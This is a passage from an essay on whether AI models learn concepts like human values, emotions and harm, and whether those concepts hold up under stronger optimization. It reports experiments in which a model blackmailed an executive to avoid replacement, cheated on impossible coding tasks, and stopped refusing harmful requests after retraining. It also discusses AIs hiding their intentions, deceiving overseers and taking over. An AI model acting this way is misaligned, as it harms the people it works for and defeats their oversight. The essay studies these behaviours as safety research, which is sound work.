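The probes were trained only on abstract descriptions, but they also detected the values in stories and in reasoning about decisions. One passage, for example, shows curiosity without mentioning it, by describing children who find a hidden diary and spend hours deciphering it. In all six models, the probe for each value scored passages about that value higher than the other nine probes did. GPT-4o wrote much of the material and also scored it, which could make the task easier. To check, Zhang and colleagues had three newer models rate the stories, and those ratings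 largely agreed with the probes' scores.

Steering also affected the models' behavior. When the researchers strengthened the direction for equality, Qwen3-8B became more likely to judge that a story was about equality and to choose the action associated with it. The other models showed the same pattern. But steering did not change how the models judged the abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors. They also mention a more likely explanation, that the descriptions were too clear-cut to leave room for a change. In the tests with stories and choices, they had left out cases on which the model was already nearly certain.

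Satiety and rest are the closest of the ten to welfare. But a probe for rest detects whether a text is about rest, and a text can be about rest because someone desperately needs it.

### Emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed evidence related to welfare concerns emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They work at Anthropic, which made the model. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged its internal activity over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average for all emotions. This gave them one direction in the model's internal activity for each emotion.

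These directions had much the same layout as human emotions. They differed most in how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion was, and second most, roughly, in how calm or intense it was. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, these two differences correlated with the human ratings at 0.81 and 0.66 respectively. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, since simpler programs might recover a similar layout from the words alone. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), which studied models' answers instead of their internal activity, found that models arrange emotions much as people do but with sharper boundaries. A model with such sharp boundaries might do badly with someone who feels both grief and relief after a long illness in the family.

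A direction might respond only to emotional words. Keeman (2026) raised this objection to earlier studies in *Whether, Not Which*, asking whether their supposed emotion circuits detect emotional meaning or just words like "devastated". *Do LLMs “Feel”?* avoided the problem by using texts with no emotion words, though it studied how models express emotions more than how they recognize them.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the matching directions became active when a prompt described a situation without naming the feeling. In one test, a user says they feel great because a dose of the painkiller Tylenol has taken away all their pain, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is dangerous, activity along the "terrified" direction increased in the later layers. The model responded to the danger even though the user reported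 feeling great, which is encouraging because an AI that cared only about reported happiness would have no reason to react to the higher dose.

The evidence that these directions carry over to other languages is weaker. Sofroniew's team cites work by Wu and colleagues, who extracted emotion features from language models and found that the features predicted how people rate the emotional tone of words in several languages.

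### What the emotion directions do

Steering along these directions had large effects. In one test, Claude works for a fictional company, learns that it is about to be replaced, and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Slightly strengthening the "desperate" direction raised this to 72%, and strengthening "calm" by the same amount lowered it to 0%. In programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they strengthened it. Sometimes it cheated without showing any sign of desperation in its writing. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this shows that the model feels anything.

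Some of the results bear on whether a model inherits care from human writing. When a user told the model that they had stopped talking to most people because it understood them better, the "loving" and "empathetic" directions were highly active both in the finished model and in an earlier version that had learned only to predict text. So at least part of the model's warm response seems to come from human writing and not from later training in good behavior, assuming that the directions mean the same thing in both versions.

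But the "loving" direction is a poor guide to what is good for someone. One user believed that their paintings predicted disasters and was afraid to paint. Normally, the model gently suggested coincidence and recommended talking to someone about the anxiety. When the researchers strengthened "loving", the model called the paintings a gift. The direction seems to track affectionate language, which is a proxy for care, and strengthening it made the response worse for the user.

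The model also used the same directions to represent the emotions of whoever was speaking, whether that was the user, the AI assistant or a character in a dialogue. It used a second, nearly unrelated set for the other speaker's emotions. Neither set was reserved for humans. If an AI's care were based on these representations, it might extend to fictional characters and other AI systems as readily as to people.

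### From a feeling to a life

Wellbeing is about how a life is going, rather than about passing emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion directions mostly track whatever feeling matters for the next few words. To look for a representation of a character's lasting emotional state, they then trained a probe on dialogues in which characters hid their feelings or talked about something else. The probe identified the right emotion among 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% by chance.

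The probe failed on ordinary documents, where it responded most to passages with little emotional content. It had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The model could still track a character's mood by looking back at earlier text when needed, without a constant signal that a probe could read. Researchers would then have trouble finding the model's overall assessment of how a person is doing, even if the model could produce one when asked.

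Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,442 concepts. Models trained only on text matched people less well on features tied to the senses and movement than on other features. Such models might therefore learn what people say and do about bodily pain more accurately than what it feels like.

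### How the evidence for each concept compares

| Concept | One direction or many? | Where it carries over | Effect on behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person or thing | Many connections | New sentences or names, but often not both | Changes the next word |
| Harmful request | One, separate from refusal | Some jailbreaks and retrained models | Leads to refusal unless something breaks the link |
| Abstract values | One probe per value | Stories and decisions | Changes judgments and choices |
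| Emotions | One per emotion | Situations that don't name the feeling | Changes preferences, honesty and tone |

The evidence is clearest for harm, because a single direction represents it, steering along that direction changes the model's judgment, and retraining hardly alters the direction. But the direction may represent forbidden requests rather than harm itself. The evidence for "person" shows that models use a distinction between people and things, which is the easy part of the concept. These experiments didn't test hard cases, such as HeLa cells or a brain emulation, that would show where a model draws the boundary.

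None of these studies looked for a representation of wellbeing itself. Emotions and values are at most parts of wellbeing, and a model could represent both accurately without combining them into a judgment about someone's life. A direct test might use two stories about Martin, the widower, in which he is equally cheerful, but because of the boat club in one and the implant in the other. Researchers could remove the emotion directions and look for another direction that still distinguishes the stories. They could then check whether it also distinguishes the woman who learned to want little from one who had a real choice, and whether steering along it changes the model's advice. Even if it did both, the direction might represent only which lives people tend to approve of.

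## Whether a learned concept survives greater capability: the dispute over generated faces

Even if a current model represented wellbeing accurately, a far more capable successor might drop that concept or push it to strange extremes. One of the clearest disputes about this danger concerns computer-generated faces. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts looked for gaps in the usual argument that advanced AI will destroy humanity. She challenged Yudkowsky's claim that human value is "fragile". He thought that if someone listed everything people value but forgot boredom, the best future according to that list might be one perfect moment repeated forever.

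Grace answered that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But networks trained on photographs don't leave out noses. Almost every portrait generated by the website This Person Does Not Exist looks normal, though Grace once saw one made of neon green goo. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, just as an adult listing human values from memory might leave out boredom. A network trained on plenty of data is more likely to get everything slightly wrong, and Yudkowsky's example of leaving out boredom shows little about small errors. Grace thought an AI that learned her values as well as networks learn faces might carry them out better than she does.

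Grace also argued that small errors in an AI's values may do no harm. People's values differ, and one person could reflect for years and reach any of several conclusions, so "human values" covers a range of values. A future shaped by an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than one shaped by some other human. She accepted that an AI might only pretend to have the values its developers wanted, in which case its real values could be almost anything.

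Soares replied on Twitter that he agreed AIs can work out what a face is, but he said the most face-like image they could produce would not look much like a human face. He would be impressed when it did. He added, as a separate objection, that someone would still have to aim the AI at the human concept.

### Typical faces and maximal faces

Grace and Soares were thinking of different operations. The website uses a *generator*, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture resembling its training photographs. One commenter set all of a generator's random numbers to zero, their most probable value, and got an ordinary face.

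Soares's test makes more sense for a *classifier*, a network that scores how likely a picture is to show a face. To find its highest-scoring picture, a program works out how brightening or darkening each pixel would change the score, makes the changes that raise it, and repeats. This tends to produce nightmarish patterns. The classifier learned only to separate real faces from other real pictures, so nothing in its training discouraged high scores for patterns no camera would record. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes a similar point. Pictures designed to fool a classifier suggest that a network we think has learned to recognize birds may have learned a "squiggly alien set" of images instead.

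People may have the same weakness. In Morton and Johnson's experiments, newborns turned toward a checkerboard designed for their eyesight far more than toward a face. One participant in the dispute expected a picture optimized to excite an adult's face detection to look bizarre too. Another answered that cartoon faces, with their exaggerated features, may already be such pictures, and that they don't disturb anyone.

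The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that current image models produce quite reasonable pictures when asked for the most cat-like image. But he leans toward the pixel-by-pixel search as the better test, because the picture a model produces on request may not be the one it would rate most cat-like, just as people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them.

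Many image systems combine a generator with a classifier. Bayes' rule shows how:

log P(picture | face) = log P(picture) + log P(face | picture) + a constant

The first term on the right measures how ordinary the picture is, and the second measures the classifier's confidence that it shows a face. Suppose an ordinary portrait has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and the classifier gives it a 90% chance of showing a face, while a weird pattern has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and the classifier gives it 100%. The portrait's total is much higher, because it gains 20 powers of ten on the first term and loses only 0.046 on the second. The pattern's total is higher only if the system weights the second term more than about 440 times as heavily as the first. Sampling typical faces and maximizing a score are therefore two ends of a scale, and systems can fall anywhere between them.

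### Which end an AI would be closer to

Participants who sided with Soares argued that people want AI to produce better results than typical ones. The most probable essay, for example, is not the best one, and by some measures would be a single word. An AI that acts on its care has to rank possible plans and choose a good one. Its concept of "good for people" must then hold up under a search that will find any mistake in it, which is much harder than recognizing ordinary examples.

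Their opponents replied that the best image systems don't work by pure maximization, and that more computing power makes their faces better rather than stranger. A capable planner might likewise combine a model of realistic plans with a judgment of which plans are good. Another participant argued that valuing something doesn't mean searching for whatever would trigger that value most strongly. For example, a woman who loves her husband doesn't look for the plan that would most strongly activate her concept of a relationship, and she wouldn't want to find it.

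Ege Erdil raised a different problem for Grace's comparison. People are almost perfect judges of whether a picture shows a face, but they are often wrong about whether a plan is good. An AI that learned from their judgments would learn which plans look good to people, including some that are awful.

This objection seems more damaging to me than Soares's, because it applies even to an AI that never searches for extremes. But it is a bigger problem for "wellbeing" than for "human", since people rarely mistake a human they meet for something else.

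The generated faces Grace cites are good evidence that networks can learn a complicated concept without leaving out anything important, but Soares was asking what happens when a powerful system chooses its actions by that concept. The example of the woman who loves her husband shows that a mind can act on a value without maximizing it, but nobody has shown that training will reliably produce such a mind.

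### Slightly wrong values under extreme optimization

An older dispute shows what Soares was worried about. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then making that happiness their basic motive. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence built to value smiles might fill space with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that such a machine would recognize smiles better than we do and not be fooled by a microscopic picture. Yudkowsky thought this reply confused how intelligent a machine is with whether it cares about the right thing.

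In a 2024 essay, which he quotes in his later one, Carlsmith gave the closest thing he had found to a formal argument that slightly wrong values lead to disaster. The argument is called *extremal Goodhart*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that measures tend to fail once people aim at them. Among the outcomes we know, a slightly wrong measure of value is correlated with the right one. An extreme search covers vastly more outcomes, and over that larger range the correlation disappears. The highest possible score on the wrong measure is then no evidence of real value, so we should expect the outcome with that score to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which most people would consider worthless.

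Carlsmith has doubts about this argument, partly because he has not seen anyone work it out rigorously, which makes it hard to tell when it applies. It also seems to prove too much. People's values differ slightly from each other's and from their own earlier values, so if any small difference were fatal, we should also be terrified of a future optimized by our neighbors. He accepts, however, that AIs differ from people much more than people differ from one another.

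He also names values to which the argument clearly does not apply. Some mainly concern preventing particular things, such as suffering. Others are "nice", meaning that they give some weight to how things go by other people's standards, as Christiano's kindness toward weak agents does. But Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that niceness would itself have to be exactly right if an AI optimized very hard for it. Soares told Christiano something similar.

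A small amount of care does not avoid the problem. Caring only a little limits the resources an AI devotes to people, but not how widely it searches for ways to use those resources. An AI that set aside a millionth of its resources for "humans" could fill that share with whatever scored highest. Even if it cared about the particular people now alive, as Christiano meant, it could search just as widely for things to do to them.

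Yudkowsky now puts less weight on near misses. According to a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he thinks current methods are too crude to produce an AI that values nearly everything we do except, say, music. He expects training to get parts of the goal roughly right in familiar cases, but he expects the best outcome by the AI's standards to be far from what its developers hoped for.

### When the AI's categories change

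A more capable AI may also come to describe the world in different terms. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent that wants to keep a room at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it learns quantum physics, its new description of the world may not include atoms, and it would then no longer know how to apply its goal. De Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*.

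His solution is to translate the new ontology back into the old one. Let U be the agent's old way of valuing states of the world, and let φ be a rule that matches each new state to one or more old states, with probabilities. The new value of a state s is then the old value of whatever it matches:

new value of s = U(φ(s))

To find φ, a program looks for matches between the old and new models of the world that let each stand in for the other. The agent should be able to translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the result of an action there, and translate that result back without losing much accuracy. The two models should also give matching predictions of what the agent will see.

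De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end, but the places in between look alike. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The table shows how the program matched the original four places with the five. The last column applies the same match to a goal that de Blanc did not test, standing in the second of the original four places.

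| New place | Matching old place | Value for "right-hand end" | Value for "second place" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over perfectly because the agent can recognize the end of a corridor of any length. The second goal partly spreads to a new place in the middle, which matches two old places equally well. The concept "human" might behave similarly. Nearly everyone now alive is as easy to recognize as the end of the corridor. A brain emulation is more like the new middle place, and an AI's old concept may not determine how much to care about it.

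De Blanc presented his method as makeshift. It works only for simple models with a fixed number of states, and it would take far too long for large ones. Even for the corridor, the program found several solutions, and he kept the best of ten attempts. An agent could avoid the problem if its goal concerned only its sensory inputs, which keep the same form when its theories change. De Blanc rejected that option because people want an AI to change the world, and the AI might learn to manipulate its inputs, which are only a proxy for the world.

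Natural abstractions should make such crises milder. Physicists kept using temperature after quantum theory arrived, as expected of a concept so close to a natural latent. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth describes what would happen if natural abstraction failed. If it failed completely, a faithful translation of "human" might be too long to fit inside the AI. If it failed less badly, the translation would fit but still be long, and developers would need great precision to instill it. Giving the AI instructions would not help, because our words would have no faithful counterpart in its ontology. The mismatch would probably grow with the AI's power. The AI would also know that its goals were bound to diverge from ours, so it would have a reason to hide its intentions.

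One commenter on Wentworth's post gave a reason to expect concepts of human values to survive greater capability. Knowing the right answer to a math problem helps someone predict the mistakes students will make on it. Similarly, people struggle to say what they would value if they were wiser and more consistent, and an AI could predict their attempts more easily if it knew what they were trying to describe. The commenter added that knowing this gives the AI no particular reason to want the same things.

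### Concepts that may fade as prediction improves

Steven Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that some of our concepts may depend on our not understanding people very well. He looked for a precise difference between advising people and manipulating them. In his view, we ordinarily think someone has been manipulated when their action traces back to another person's free will instead of their own, and we imagine free will as having no earlier cause. But everyone's wishes have causes, including what other people tell them, even when it is just a true fact.

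An AI that could foresee how every sentence would alter someone's wishes might have little use for the distinction. Byrnes compares such an AI to a person balancing a pile of rocks, who never wonders whether the rocks are acting freely. If he is right, greater capability would threaten the rough respect for autonomy that Christiano thought would rule out the worst outcomes.

I find this worrying but not conclusive. Many people believe that all their choices have causes and still object to being brainwashed. Temperature also summarizes what an observer can't track in detail, and it remains useful. Byrnes considers that comparison and a related proposal, that an agent is something whose goals we can predict more easily than its methods. He points out that someone brainwashed into making paperclips could pursue them very cleverly and would still count as an agent by that definition. This is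 a good objection, but it doesn't rule out a better definition.

### To keep correcting an AI's desires or to stop

Developers could try to fix a drifting concept by continuing to train the AI, but Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) that this has its own dangers. He considers a future AI that works somewhat like a brain, with one process that learns what is true and another that uses a reward signal to adjust what the AI wants. The longer the second process runs, the better the AI's desires fit the reward, including its flaws. If the reward includes positive feedback from people, the AI may eventually want to kidnap their families to force them to give good feedback.

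The alternative is for developers to stop adjusting the AI's desires at some point. They might find the concept "human flourishing" inside the AI, make the AI strongly desire it, and block any change to that desire. The AI might also protect its own desires, as a person may refuse to try cigarettes for fear of coming to want them. That would be good if its desires were good, but an AI with bad desires would have the same reason to protect them.

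Byrnes's main worry about freezing an AI's desires is that its concepts keep changing as it learns. "Flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations, and in a new situation some may apply while others don't. The same is true of "corrigibility", roughly an AI's readiness to help people and accept their correction. Byrnes's example is talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which fits some of our associations with corrigibility and conflicts with others. A person would think it over and consult their feelings. An AI with a frozen desire might decide almost at random or do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones that it had no feelings about, and become indifferent.

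Byrnes says we may not notice this danger because we use "flourishing" largely to mean "good". When asked whether an unfamiliar way of life counts as flourishing, we consult all our moral feelings and then apply the word. The concept seems to extend correctly to new cases because those feelings guide how we apply it, but an AI might have the word without the feelings.

One could object that language models already give sensible answers about strange science-fiction scenarios. Byrnes replies that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so those scenarios are not really new to the models. A commenter on his essay was more optimistic, arguing that models such as Claude seem to reason from their own moral intuitions, wherever these come from. The commenter also thought people learn much of their morality from culture, since for most of history they lived beside slaves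 without objecting, and they came to condemn slavery partly through arguments that an AI can read.

That is a serious reply, and it gives an AI trained on human writing a better chance than Byrnes allows. But the same history shows that reflection can lead people to reject what nearly everyone once accepted. An AI that reflects as we do might also reject something we would want it to keep.

Byrnes also points out that to judge a new technology, an AI has to judge the world that would exist after people adopted it, and that world may have different natural abstractions from ours. If people could copy and merge their minds, for example, "person" might no longer be the most useful way to divide them up. Even if every capable learner today forms the same concept of a person, that agreement would not tell an AI what to care about in a world it had changed that much.

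### Milder searches and better concepts

If extreme optimization causes the problem, an AI could search less hard. Developers already do something similar when they train language models to earn high ratings. They usually penalize a model for straying far from typical behavior, because the ratings are reliable only for such behavior.

An AI limited in this way would give up some quality for familiarity. It would lose little with faces, since a good face is a typical one. A participant in the 2022 dispute predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would produce nightmarish images if a classifier steered it toward faces. Good futures may be missing from an AI's training data in the same way, because the past contains nothing quite like them.

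A search that stays close to realistic pictures can still find errors in a learned concept. *DiG IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2024) uses an image generator to search for pictures that expose a classifier's systematic mistakes, including pictures on which two classifiers disagree as much as possible.

However, a mild search could be enough for inherited care, because an AI that wanted people to go on living roughly as they do now would have little need to invent anything. The danger would come from a system that searched mildly only because its developers made it do so, and searched harder once they could no longer control it.

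Another reply is that the AI's concepts will improve along with its power to search. Developers can train a better classifier whenever they train a better generator, which makes the classifier harder to exploit when searching for the face it scores highest. This works as long as someone supplies correct labels. If developers stopped training the classifier and kept training the generator, the generator would probably learn to produce whatever fooled the classifier.

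People can label faces indefinitely, but they can't reliably judge the plans of a system much more capable than they are. The system might present a plan that looks good but hides something terrible. To prevent this, people would have to make deceiving them at least as hard as doing the task they had set. If the AI took over, nobody could correct it unless it wanted to be corrected.

### Refusing harmful actions

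Carlsmith's 2025 essay argues for lowering the standard that an AI's concepts have to meet. He accepts that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a worthless world if it optimized them hard enough. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, and should not build one they would trust to run the universe. A safe instruction-following AI mainly needs to reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

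He compares recognizing cats in unfamiliar photographs with creating the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers recognize cats fairly well, even though small changes that no person would notice can fool them. Rejecting a harmful action resembles recognizing a cat, because the AI only has to sort the options in front of it. Similarly, an honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, without looking for the most honest act in the world.

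Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The AI could still be safe if the two also matched in the dangerous situations it actually faced. People's concepts of honesty differ too. Bob and Sally may disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases, but if we trust Sally in some unusual situation, their disagreement is not enough reason to distrust Bob there. If schmonesty did lead to odd behavior, that behavior might not be dangerous, since most strange actions are not attempts to take over the world.

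This argument makes small errors in an AI's concept of "human" or "harm" much less worrying. An AI that would not kill people needs to recognize them, but it doesn't need to know what the best possible human would be. The retrained models kept an accurate representation of harmful requests, which suggests that this recognition is achievable. But the same models stopped refusing those requests, which is less encouraging about whether an AI would act on what it recognizes.

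Carlsmith discusses several ways refusal could fail. People will want some AIs to pursue ambitious goals over years, and an ambitious system will tend to look for gaps in its own restrictions. If it refuses to lie, it may find a route to power that involves no lies. If the restrictions are too weak, the AI will override them when the stakes are high, and if they are too strong, it may try so hard to avoid any chance of lying that it is useless. A change in the AI's ontology could also loosen a restriction, if its concept of lying depended on the old ontology.

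Carlsmith relies partly on people limiting what an AI can do. He thinks the traditional argument would predict that even an AI with ideal human morals would take over if it had countless easy ways to do so, because it would find a virtuous one. His case is therefore strongest for moderately capable systems, which people can still test and restrain. Even with these systems, developers have to train an AI where it can't seize power and trust it to behave the same way where it can, and an AI that was hiding its aims would pass every test. He still calls it extremely scary to depend on powerful systems with strange motives.

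A commenter doubted that training would make such restrictions part of the AI's main goals. The restrictions might only constrain those goals from outside, and a clever enough system could learn to have disobedient thoughts that its overseers could not detect.

Refusal also protects people at an earlier stage than inherited care does. Christiano and Soares asked what an AI would do with humans after taking over, whereas Carlsmith hopes that it will refuse to take over. If it refuses, its ideas about the best possible human matter much less, because people can still object to them. Otherwise, people would depend on whatever the AI still cared about.
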